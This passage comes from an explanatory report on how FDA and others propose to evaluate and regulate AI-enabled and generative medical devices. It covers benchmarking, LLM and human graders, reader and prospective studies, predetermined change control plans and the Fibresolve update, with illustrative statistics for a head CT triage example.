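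Lenz points out that benchmarking and the clinical checks that follow it are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. New names for these steps could confuse manufacturers that have to fit generative functions into larger products with existing test records. Still, the ten elements are a useful addition to a manufacturer's own hazard list.

### People and language models as graders

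Somebody has to judge a paragraph of advice, because it can't simply be marked right or wrong like a bleed detector's output. According to Innolitics, FDA's principles call for setting methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and for using scoring guides that experts have validated or that follow clinical guidelines. The graders should be independent of the manufacturer and the developer of the foundation model.

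Expert graders are expensive and disagree with one another. According to FDA's summary, Aldo Badano told the advisory committee meeting on generative AI that expert evaluation is adaptable and clinically relevant but subjective and resource-intensive. His team was also working on automated evaluation of AI-written radiology conclusions. Such evaluation needs careful oversight to prevent leakage between models.

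FDA's paper allows for a language model as grader, but its expectations about independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Independence is harder to establish for a language model than for a doctor. If the grader and the device use the same foundation model, both may have learned the same outdated dose, in which case the grader will mark the error as correct. Models from different companies may also share the error if they were trained on the same web pages.

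Innolitics adds its own condition that the manufacturer should validate the grader on a subsample that people have also graded. It suggests that people could grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a language model could then learn to grade the rest. The condition is sensible, though Innolitics sells this kind of work.

High overall agreement with experts can hide missed dangerous errors, however. In a 2024 proposal, Innolitics had engineers and radiologists audit the grader against a benchmark of more than 95% acceptance. If 20 of 1,000 answers contained a dangerous error, a grader that approved every answer would agree with the experts 98% of the time and find none of the errors. The manufacturer should therefore report separately how many dangerous errors the grader catches. With only 20 such errors, that figure would be imprecise. If the grader caught 16, the 95% confidence interval for its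 detection rate would run from about 58% to 92%. A better validation set would include many more dangerous answers, chosen or written on purpose.

FDA is also considering whether outside organisations could run parts of the assessment, supply expert graders or keep test data secret from manufacturers. WSGR notes that the agency cites two of its existing programmes as possible models, one that accredits testing laboratories and another that qualifies tools for evaluating devices.

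### Examining software like a doctor

FDA calls its approach competency-based and models it partly on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. Medical boards test a sample of a new doctor's knowledge rather than every case the doctor might meet, and senior doctors then supervise the new doctor's work.

FDA draws on three earlier proposals. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a 2026 article in which Patel and Blumenthal propose that generative AI take certification exams, work under expert supervision as a resident does, and recertify over time. They argue that evaluating every possible interaction before sale would be infeasible. They present their idea as an alternative to treating generative AI as a traditional medical device, and suggest that either FDA or a new public-private board could certify the models. Patel works at Google,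 which develops such models.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a more specific proposal in JAMA in April 2026, which Bergman explained in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI that provides primary care would have to match or beat the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it succeeded, it would receive a licence for particular tasks in a particular setting, renewable every year or two. They want Congress to create a new office to run the scheme. A group led by Bressman proposed a similar licence in 2025, with "AI national board examinations" followed by a supervised pilot, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*.

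The third proposal supports the idea less strongly. Freyer and colleagues discuss regulating AI agents like medical professionals, but only as a long-term option. They consider voluntary alternative pathways and rules that adapt to real-world performance more realistic, according to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025).

The main objection to the analogy is that an exam score predicts less about a model than about a physician. An exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs, and it works because people who have the tested abilities usually have the others too. Someone who can calculate an insulin dose for a patient with kidney disease can almost certainly remember an allergy the patient mentioned ten minutes earlier. A model might do the calculation perfectly and lose track of the allergy. Examiners don't test for this because doctors who pass rarely have the problem.

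Weidinger, Raji and colleagues argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that fixed tests are poorly suited to showing how a deployed system performs, partly because they usually omit its users. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people and the system interact. Bergman draws a similar lesson from a hospital model for predicting sepsis, where good results reported by the vendor did not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients.

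The objection is strong against an exam alone, but all of these proposals include more than an exam. Bergman's plan includes supervised work with patients, and FDA would follow benchmarking with clinical checks. FDA's ten elements also cover some abilities that medical examiners assume candidates have, such as consistency over a long conversation. It seems reasonable to treat failing the exam as a good reason to reject a device, and passing it as permission to begin testing the device with clinicians and patients.

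### Leaked, saturated and unrepresentative tests

A test is less informative if the model has already seen the questions. Foundation models learn from large amounts of text, which may include public medical exams and their answers. If 30% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 80% of the new ones, it will score 86%. The manufacturer often can't check for this, because another company trained the model and may not reveal what data it used. Testers can rewrite the questions with different patients, numbers and wording, and see whether the score drops.

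Developers can also fit a product to a test without any leak. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, who work at FDA, warn in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) of "train-to-the-test overfitting", in which a developer improves results on one test set but worsens them on other tasks and data. This would be harder if an independent body kept the test data secret. But if the device sends each question to a foundation model on another company's servers, the testers would need that company to agree not to keep the questions or train on them.

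A benchmark is saturated when most competitors score close to the maximum. On a test of 500 questions, scores of 98% and 99% differ by five questions, a gap that could easily result from luck or errors in the answer key. A saturated benchmark can still screen out poor products, but it can't show which of two good ones is safer.

Test cases may also differ from real ones. An exam question typically gives the patient's age, symptoms, medicines and test results in clear sentences. A real patient might write "feel weird since lunch" and mention insulin only when asked. According to WSGR, FDA suggests that synthetic data and virtual patients could make tests more standard and easier to automate, and asks how manufacturers should account for how they differ from reality. A language model playing a patient may describe symptoms more clearly than a real patient would.

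Even realistic scenarios cover only what their writers, or the programs those writers built, could produce. If nobody thinks of a patient who reports her husband's glucose reading as well as her own, no scenario will test whether the device confuses the two. Weidinger and colleagues recommend using records of real interactions to improve later tests. These records would help with the next device, but few exist when a manufacturer submits the first product of its kind.

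### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

Suppose the manufacturer gives an early version of the head CT software a simpler test, with 100 bleeds in each of four scenarios. The software misses 100 of the 400, or 25%. Its miss rate in a hospital could be different, because the manufacturer chose difficult cases and used the same number from each scenario. To estimate the real rate, the manufacturer has to weight the miss rate in each scenario by that scenario's share of all bleeds, as in the stratified sample, and also include ordinary bleeds. The shares below are invented, and assume that no bleed belongs to two groups.

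| Type of case | Miss rate | Share of all bleeds | Contribution to overall miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| New scanner | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Post-surgical anatomy | 35% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Rare bleed | 20% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Ordinary bleeds | 8% | 82.8% | 6.6% |
| All bleeds | | 100% | 10.4% |

The expected miss rate is about 10%, compared with 25% in the test scenarios. The manufacturer could also have made the test result look better by adding easy cases. Adding 600 bleeds that the software always detects would lower its miss rate on the test to 10% without improving the software.

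The cases within each scenario have to be typical as well as correctly weighted. If the manufacturer blurred its scans more than real patients' movements do, the 30% would be too high even with an accurate estimate of how often blur occurs.

Some scenarios have no known frequency. When a program searches through thousands of artificial bleeds for ones that the software misses, the number it finds depends mostly on how long it searches. The same is true when a tester writes conversations to trick a chatbot. These failures are worth fixing, but the manufacturer can't use them to calculate a failure rate.

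A reviewer needs the separate result for each scenario as well as the weighted total, because a failure in a scenario with a small weight can be important yet barely change the total. If the software missed every rare bleed instead of one in five, the overall miss rate would rise by only 0.16 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary study to detect.

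## Confirming performance in clinical use

The head CT software can perform well on stored scans and constructed scenarios but still do little for patients, because neither test includes the radiologists who receive its alerts. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms had a similar problem. In the early 2000s, the US agency that runs Medicare gave doctors a financial incentive to use it, but a later study found that physicians performed no better with the software, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, present this as a warning for newer devices.

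### Failures that appear only in use

A radiologist who has worked with accurate alerts for six months may start to skim scans that arrive without one. If the software then misses a faint bleed, the radiologist may miss it too, even though they would have found it before the hospital bought the software. Better software can make this over-reliance worse, because users see fewer errors to keep them careful. Generative devices can also cause this in another way. Their human-like way of presenting information can give users an impression of human intelligence, as advisers pointed out in FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024).

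Staff can also start to ignore alerts that are as accurate as before. Gerke and colleagues discuss an example from FDA's 2019 discussion paper, in which software monitors a patient's vital signs and warns staff when the patient is about to become unstable. The manufacturer retrains the software, which can now warn staff 15 minutes ahead with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate. But a nurse who responds to the early warning may find a patient who seems fine, decide that the alert was false, and take the next one less seriously.

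Changes to the workflow can harm patients even if everyone responds to alerts as intended. In the hospital with 10,000 head scans a year, the software sends 900 correct alerts and 900 false ones, and misses 100 bleeds. Suppose scans used to wait an hour on average, and radiologists now open flagged scans after ten minutes. They can't read more scans per day than before, so the average wait stays at an hour and unflagged scans wait about 71 minutes. The 900 patients with flagged bleeds have their scans read 50 minutes sooner, while the 100 with missed bleeds wait about 11 minutes longer.

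On average, a scan with a bleed now waits 16 minutes instead of 60. If radiologists tire of the false alarms and take 40 minutes to open flagged scans, that average rises to 42 minutes. More than half of the time saved is lost, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

Staff may also gradually start to use a device in ways that its manufacturer never tested. Armoundas and Singh (2026), in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, call this "human drift" and warn that it can happen despite technical guardrails. It is harder to spot with open-ended devices, whose intended use is hard to define.

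### Reader studies

The usual way to measure a device's effect on clinicians before sale is a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the device. Each reader serves as their own comparison, so a difference between the two readings can't come from one group having better radiologists. The readings are normally several weeks apart so that memories of the cases fade, and half of the readers start with the device. The analysis has to allow for differences among readers as well as among cases, because the manufacturer wants to draw conclusions about radiologists who weren't in the study.

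Suppose the head CT manufacturer recruits 12 radiologists to read 240 scans, half of them with bleeds. The software would miss about 12 of 120 randomly selected bleeds, but the manufacturer includes 30 that the software misses to see what radiologists do when an alert should have appeared and didn't. The results below are invented.

| Bleeds | Radiologists detect without the software | Radiologists detect with the software |
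| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the software (90) | 92% | 97% |
| Missed by the software (30) | 80% | 70% |
| All, weighted for a hospital where the software flags 90% | 90.8% | 94.3% |

Among 1,000 bleeds at a hospital, radiologists using the software would find 45 more of the bleeds it flags and ten fewer of those it misses. The software is worth having on these figures, but it makes some patients worse off, and the overall average doesn't show this. A reviewer who sees separate results for flagged and missed bleeds can ask for better training or a reminder on unflagged scans. The study should also report how often false alarms lead radiologists to see bleeding that isn't there.

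Conditions in a reader study differ from those in a hospital. Half of the scans in the study show a bleed, compared with one in ten in the hospital, so readers are more alert than usual. No phone calls interrupt them. They also use the software for only a few days, too short a time for trust or irritation to build up. Since no patient is waiting, the study can't measure delays.

### Assessing the whole system

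Gerke and colleagues conclude that regulators should assess the whole system, meaning the device together with its users and their setting, because results depend on staffing, training, workflow and even payment. For example, FDA might authorise a device on the understanding that physicians can always overrule it, but they will rarely do so if an insurer pays only for what the device recommends. A device can also lose its value because something else in the hospital changes. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024) describe software at UC San Diego Health that looked for COVID-19 on chest X-rays and at first influenced decisions in 20% of cases. The software became less relevant as COVID testing improved, and the hospital stopped using it in 2020.

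If applied fully, the argument could lead regulators to authorise a device separately for each hospital, with each authorisation tied to the hospital's staffing, its workflow and perhaps particular trained users. Gerke and colleagues find a loose precedent in Britain, where a regulator licenses individual clinics to perform mitochondrial replacement and also approves each patient. Mitochondrial replacement is a fertility technique for preventing certain inherited diseases.

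A premarket reviewer can't examine every hospital. If 1,000 hospitals each wanted ten AI devices, FDA would have to decide 10,000 applications, and it authorised only 335 AI devices in 2025. Many of its decisions would soon be out of date, because hospitals often change staff and equipment. FDA might also need new legal powers, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Gerke and colleagues accept most of these objections and call full system review "out of reach for today's regulators".

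Gerke and colleagues propose smaller steps instead. FDA could require fuller studies of how doctors and nurses react to a device's output, training for users, and trials in the settings where the manufacturer plans to sell it. When FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, it required a training programme on how to take and process good images. They also suggest testing versions of a device that leave users more or less discretion. They note that a more autonomous device may be easier to assess, since its results depend less on how people respond to it.

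The smaller steps seem right for premarket review. A reviewer can ask for evidence from a few hospitals that differ in size, staffing and equipment, and leave local checks to each buyer. Armoundas and Singh recommend that every site test a device on its own data before using it. At FDA's November 2024 committee meeting, Keith Dreyer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham proposed that FDA consider giving organisations that deploy devices formal responsibilities of this kind.

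Local checks would be hard for small hospitals. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, warned that heavier requirements could create a "digital divide", because many rural hospitals lack the data systems to meet them. Small hospitals also have fewer patients. One that takes 600 head scans a year might see five bleeds a month. In a month, it could confirm that scans reach the software and that alerts reach the radiologist, but five bleeds would be too few to tell whether the software detects 90% of bleeds or 70%. Small hospitals would have to pool their data or rely on results from larger ones.

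### The committee's advice in November 2024

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting to generative AI devices. By then, FDA had authorised about 950 AI-enabled devices and counted none of them as generative.

The committee advised FDA that manufacturers should report, before sale, how a device performs in different populations and settings and how much its results vary when it repeats a task. They should also report its rates of errors and hallucinations (false content it generates), how serious the errors are, and the results of stress tests. Members wanted each submission to describe how people would interact with the device and what expertise users would need. They also wanted a plan for monitoring the device after sale, especially if little was known about its foundation model.

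The committee wanted clinical validation at individual sites in addition to standalone tests. It considered human oversight essential but said that training clinicians would not be enough to guarantee safety. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), members asked about preference testing, in which clinicians or patients choose between outputs. Preference alone is a risky measure because people may prefer a wrong answer that is better worded than the correct one.

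The committee advised only that the amount of evidence should match the device's risk, and set no sample sizes or pass marks. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which cites the meeting as its origin, describes studies that could supply that evidence.

### FDA's five approaches

FDA calls these studies clinical confirmation, and they would follow benchmarking. The paper lists five approaches, which Innolitics summarises in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

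**Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on inputs from past patients, as in the standalone study of the head CT software. For a chatbot that tells people whether to seek emergency care, the inputs might be 2,000 messages that patients once sent to a clinic. Manufacturers could add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. The test can show whether the chatbot's first reply to each message was sound, but it shows little about the rest of the conversation, because the patients in the archive were answering a nurse's questions, not the chatbot's. The test doesn't change anyone's care, so the main risk to patients is a loss of privacy.

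In a **shadow deployment**, the device runs in a working hospital, but clinicians don't see its output. Over three months, the example hospital would send the head CT software about 2,500 scans, 250 of them with bleeds. The manufacturer would learn how many scans arrive incomplete, how often alerts are false at the hospital's real rate of bleeding, and how the software handles the local scanners. It could also check whether each alert came before the radiologist opened the scan. If 60 of 225 correct alerts came afterward, those 60 would have been too late to help.

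Shadow deployment can't reveal over-reliance or ignored alerts, because the care team doesn't see the output. It also works poorly for a chatbot, for the same reason an archive does. Hiding the output protects patients from wrong advice but also withholds any benefit. If the software flags a bleed that the radiologist missed, someone should find out quickly, so the study needs a person outside the care team to check such disagreements every day.

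Peter Elkin, a member of the 2024 committee, cautioned that one clinician's correction of an AI output may be wrong, and that judging those disagreements fairly may require several experts or information about what later happened to the patient.

**Standardized patient interactions** use trained actors, as medical schools do. An actor might complain to the chatbot of indigestion and mention pain in his left arm only if asked. The test can show that the chatbot fails to ask, forgets an earlier answer or gives instructions that a listener misunderstands. Doctors can be compared directly with the chatbot by giving them the same actor and script. But actors follow a script and aren't frightened or in pain. They face no medical risk, because they don't act on the advice. The method is an exception to FDA's order, since patient exposure is lower than in a shadow deployment.

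In **clinician adjudication**, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases. In a blinded version, they don't know whether the device or a person produced the output. It is partly a way to score the other studies, since the output could come from an archive or a shadow deployment. Clinicians can catch errors that a simple answer key would miss, and judge how much they matter. The risk to patients depends on whether the output has already influenced their care.

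Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners told the 2024 committee about a generative AI system that drafts the impression, the part of a radiology report that states the conclusions. A radiologist then edits the draft. Expert radiologists compared the drafts with the edited versions for 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of drafts, including wrong numbers, confusion of left and right, unsuitable recommendations and missed findings. FDA's minutes give the error rate after editing as 1% in one passage and 0.5% in another.

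Editing therefore removed between 79% and 90% of the errors, which is good evidence that the radiologists were not simply approving the drafts. But between five and ten of every 1,000 reports still contained a significant error after a radiologist checked them. The minutes give no error rate for reports that radiologists wrote without AI, so we can't tell from these figures whether the system made reports safer. Pranav Rajpurkar, another speaker, outlined a trial that could answer this by comparing AI drafts with standard care. He said experts' own reports were often preferred to AI reports, especially for abnormal cases, although AI drafts saved radiologists time.

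**Prospective studies** follow patients whose care the device can influence, sometimes in a randomised trial. Of the five approaches, only this one can directly measure whether patients are treated sooner or recover better. It also exposes patients to harm from missed bleeds and delays, so it needs independent oversight and rules for stopping early. Even a good trial may overstate a device's performance, because hospitals that volunteer tend to be well organised, and staff may follow instructions more carefully while researchers are watching.

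In a trial of the head CT software, researchers could turn the alerts on and off for whole weeks, in random order, and compare how long scans with bleeds waited. They could not simply randomize individual patients, because all patients wait in the same queue, and an alert for a patient in one group would delay patients in the other. They should report the waits for missed bleeds separately.

The FDA's paper says clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asks in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) for examples of when a shadow deployment would be enough. Lenz considers all five approaches reasonable and notes precedents in other types of device.

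A sensible answer to the Chamber would depend on where the main risk lies. If a device measures the volume of a bleed and a radiologist checks every outline, a shadow deployment may reveal most of what could go wrong. For the head CT triage software, the highest-scoring failure in the risk analysis was a radiologist postponing scans that had no alerts. A shadow deployment can't detect that, but a few weeks of prospective study could.

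### Comparing open-ended output with clinicians

FDA's paper, as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), suggests two standards for judging open-ended output: "a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care" and "a median clinician in practice".

The choice of standard can decide whether a device passes. Suppose a panel grades replies to 200 patient messages without knowing who wrote them. It accepts 88% of the chatbot's replies and 85% of those from the median general practitioner (GP) among 15. The chatbot would pass if it had to beat the median GP, but if the panel had to accept 95% of replies, it would fail, and so would most of the doctors. It makes sense to use both standards, so that the panel decides which replies are acceptable and practising clinicians set the score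 to beat.

Dangerous replies need a separate comparison. If six of the chatbot's replies could have caused serious harm, compared with only two of the median GP's, a higher overall score does little to make up for the added risk.

FDA also asks whether the reference clinicians should be generalists or specialists. The fairest choice is usually whoever would otherwise do the task. A chatbot that replaces a call to a nurse doesn't need to match a cardiologist, unless its manufacturer claims it does. When a clinician uses the device, the paper suggests measuring the two as a team. The natural comparison is then the same clinician working alone, as in a reader study.

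### How many cases are enough?

FDA concedes that such studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", meaning they may be too small to show an effect on patients' health. It asks how large they should be. Lenz considers this the main difficulty. Innolitics suggests measuring an error rate, using a language model as the main grader, and setting the study's size the same way as for a study of sensitivity and specificity.

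That would work for common errors, but a study must be much larger to rule out small increases in danger. Suppose clinicians give dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, and the manufacturer must show that its chatbot's rate is no more than half a percentage point higher. Even if the chatbot is exactly as safe as the clinicians, the study would need about 6,200 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this. With a margin of two percentage points, about 390 would be enough, but the chatbot could then pass with nearly three times the clinicians' rate of dangerous advice. Statisticians can calculate the size of the study only after FDA has decided how much extra danger it would accept.

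Effects on survival are also hard to measure. If 30% of patients with bleeds die within a month and faster reading would reduce that to 28%, a trial would need about 8,000 patients with bleeds in each group. The example hospital would take 16 years to see that many, and turning alerts on and off by the week would probably increase the number needed. Waiting times are much easier to study, because a drop from 60 minutes to 16 would be clear after a few hundred bleeds. Reviewers would then have to rely on other research to judge how much a wait 44 minutes shorter helps patients.

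## Authorising future changes in advance

These tests all cover a single version of the head CT software. Within a year of clearance, its manufacturer may want to release another, because a large hospital group has bought scanners from a third maker or because 5,000 newly labelled scans could make the model more accurate. Updating the software for either reason could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so FDA would ordinarily expect a new 510(k). The median review takes 134 days, so a manufacturer that improved its model every three months would file its next submission before FDA had decided on the last.

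European law also requires changes to a model to be reassessed. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead companies to sell devices with a static model. A static model gradually loses accuracy as patients, equipment and clinical practice change, so strict review of every change can leave patients with an outdated device.

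A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets FDA review a change to a device before the manufacturer makes it. The manufacturer describes the change and the test it must pass, and FDA examines both along with the original device. If the changed device later passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking FDA again.

### From discussion paper to law

FDA introduced the idea in its April 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave it a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* recounts. Under the section, a manufacturer doesn't need a new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change consistent with a plan FDA has cleared or approved. The changed device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA may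 require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements and a duty to notify users if the changed device doesn't work as intended.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the section covers every type of device, with or without software. The section mentions only the 510(k) and PMA routes, but FDA also authorises plans through De Novo requests under another part of the Act.

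FDA gave detailed advice for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued on 4 December 2024 after a draft in April 2023. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final version stayed close to the draft but widened its scope from machine learning to AI in general.

FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The agency's web page for *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) does not list any changes from the earlier version, from December. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe the reissue in terms that would also fit the December version. Mondaq's copy of their alert, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, mentions the same flowchart, the same rule about predicates and the same number of example scenarios. The reissue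 therefore seems to have left the main policy unchanged.

Plans are optional. A manufacturer without one can still change its device through ordinary submissions.

### What goes into a plan

FDA recommends three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but "retrain the model on new scans of the same type to raise sensitivity from 90% to at least 92%" could qualify. Other suitable changes include accepting images from another make of scanner, adding a simple input such as the patient's age, and improving performance in a subgroup that the original intended use already covers.

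The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes and whether every hospital will get the same version. If versions will differ, the plan explains which local conditions justify this. The plan must also state whether people or software will carry out the updates. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. Such updates raise further problems after sale. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing medical AI after sale, reports that in practice marketed devices generally stay locked after authorisation.

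The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management** covers where new data will come from, who will decide the right answers, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from developers. It also covers how newer cases will supplement or replace old ones, so that the test reflects current patients and care.
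- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what will trigger the work, such as the arrival of a certain number of new scans or a measured shift in the data. A change to the model's architecture needs its own justification.
- **Performance evaluation** covers the study design, the statistics and the acceptance criteria. The manufacturer compares the changed device with both the original version and the latest one, and checks that features it didn't mean to change still work.
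- **Update procedures** cover how the new version will reach hospitals, what users will learn about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it. FDA's questions for manufacturers include whether they can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

The comparison with the original version keeps small losses from adding up over several updates, as they can along a chain of predicates.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination. Suppose the head CT manufacturer plans to lower the alert threshold and to accept scans from a third maker. Each change might be acceptable separately, but if the third maker's images are noisier, the two together could produce more false alarms than radiologists will tolerate. The assessment should identify that possibility and point to a test in the protocol that would detect it.

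FDA reviews the plan as part of the device. If the plan has problems that the manufacturer can't resolve, the agency can still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Changing a plan later generally requires a new submission, as does making a significant change to the device that the plan doesn't cover. After such a change to the device, the manufacturer must establish the plan again for the new version.

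The manufacturer's internal controls are important because its own staff decide whether an update has passed. They must document the change and keep the results, which FDA would otherwise receive in a submission. FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA if the manufacturing methods or controls break the agency's quality rules, and it can sometimes withhold clearance of a plan in a 510(k) for similar reasons.

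### Is a particular change covered?

FDA's flowchart has two main steps. The manufacturer first checks whether the plan's description lists the change. If it does, the manufacturer checks whether it has followed the methods and met the performance requirements in the protocol. If both answers are yes, it can document the change and release the new version.

If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply, and the manufacturer judges whether the change is significant enough to need a submission. A listed change made without following the protocol will probably need a submission, because plans contain only changes that would normally require review.

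FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices. One, which resembles the head CT software, examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to raise sensitivity by retraining and to add new makes of X-ray machine. In the example, the retrained model reaches the planned sensitivity, and its performance on the new and old machines is statistically equivalent. The manufacturer updates the labelling and releases the new version without a submission.

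Another example is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. That requires a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The software may be better, but FDA has not reviewed the claim that it can predict instability or considered how nurses would respond to early warnings.

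A change can also start under a plan but then depart from it. In a third example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs to make a new submission, even if the results look good. This is strict, but a manufacturer that could choose a new reference standard after starting work might choose one that made its model look better.

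FDA calls it a deviation when a manufacturer doesn't or can't follow its plan. Deviating generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seize it or seek a court order. A manufacturer can decide not to make a planned change, or send FDA an ordinary submission for it instead, without deviating.

What happens after a failed test is less clear. The protocol should state that the manufacturer will record an "unresolvable failure" and not release the change, but the manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Baumhardt reads this as allowing release if the failure can be resolved and the retest succeeds.

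Retesting an update is reasonable if, say, a file transfer corrupted half the scans, but it would be risky if manufacturers could find an excuse to retest after any bad result. An update with a 20% chance of passing each test would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts on fresh scans. Before they authorise the plan, reviewers should ask for a short list of acceptable reasons for retesting.

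### Which version is the predicate?

Under section 515C, a 510(k) applicant whose predicate has a plan must compare its device with the version of the predicate that FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. Suppose the head CT software detected 90% of bleeds at clearance and detects 94% after two planned updates. A competitor that chooses it as a predicate would have to compare its product with the 90% version.

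The rule ties the comparison to evidence that FDA has reviewed. FDA may never have seen the test results for the updated version, and a competitor would have even less access to them. The rule would also prevent the competitor from using a sensitivity of 87% as its standard if the updates had lowered sensitivity to that level.

The drawback is that the standard doesn't rise when the predicate improves. The competitor could get clearance for a product whose sensitivity to bleeds is four percentage points lower than that of the one hospitals already use. This changes if the original manufacturer later obtains a new 510(k) for the updated device, because that version can then serve as a predicate.

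### A plan for the head CT device

Suppose the manufacturer expects many of its customers to buy scanners from a third maker. A short plan for that change might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Change | Retrain the model with 5,000 scans from the third maker's scanners, then accept that maker's scans at every hospital |
| Test on the new maker | 600 scans with bleeds and 600 without, from ten hospitals that supplied no training data; three radiologists decide the right answers |
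| Criterion | The software flags at least 528 of the bleeds and leaves at least 528 of the other scans unflagged |
| Test on the original makers | 600 scans with bleeds and 600 without, none used before, run through both the old and the new version |
| Criterion | The 95% confidence intervals for the changes in sensitivity and specificity stay above −3 percentage points |
| Release | Engineers install the update; the labelling names the third maker and gives the new results |
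| If either test fails | The manufacturer records the failure and keeps the old version in use, which continues to block the third maker's scans |

The plan faces a legal difficulty because the intended-use statement names two scanner makers, and adding a third would change the official indications. FDA generally expects planned changes to stay within the indications, but says it may accept some changes that specify use with an additional device. The manufacturer should settle this with reviewers before submitting, and FDA encourages such discussions.

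The figure of 528 comes from the original study's criterion for sensitivity. If the software flags 528 of 600 bleeds, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is just above 85%. A version that really detects 90% of bleeds and leaves 90% of other scans unflagged would pass both parts of the test about nine times in ten. With only 300 scans of each kind, the same version would fail about half the time by chance. A manufacturer that saves money by using a smaller test set may therefore have to abandon a good update.

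The second test is needed because retraining can change results on scans the manufacturer did not intend to affect. Suppose that, among the 600 bleeds on the original makers' scanners, the old and new versions each detect 15 that the other misses. The estimated change in sensitivity is zero, with an interval from about −1.8 to +1.8 points, so the update passes.

If the new version fails and the developers study the bleeds it missed, they will need fresh test scans for the next one. The plan should specify how many more attempts the manufacturer may make, if any. Otherwise the manufacturer could keep retraining and testing until one version passed by chance.

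### The Fibresolve update

In 2024, for example, FDA authorised IMVARIA's Fibresolve software along with a change plan, through De Novo request DEN220040. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related conditions. Doctors sometimes have to remove lung tissue to be sure of the diagnosis, which carries a risk of serious complications.

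Version 1 used only the CT scan. For version 2, the company added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the two models' results. If the breathing measurement is missing, it uses version 1 instead.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres. The company had tested version 1 on this group, and none of the patients had been in the training data. Specialists had agreed on each diagnosis, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of patients. Eighty-three patients had IPF.

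Version 2 had to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity. The plan also required it to be non-inferior to version 1 with a margin of ten percentage points, so the confidence interval for each difference had to stay above −10 points.

| All 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
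| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed comfortably. The two versions gave different answers for only ten patients and, judging from the percentages, version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, version 2 would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Among the 137 patients with the thin-slice scans that Fibresolve is meant for, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5%, a difference of one patient. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, call the improvements modest and don't claim they are statistically significant.

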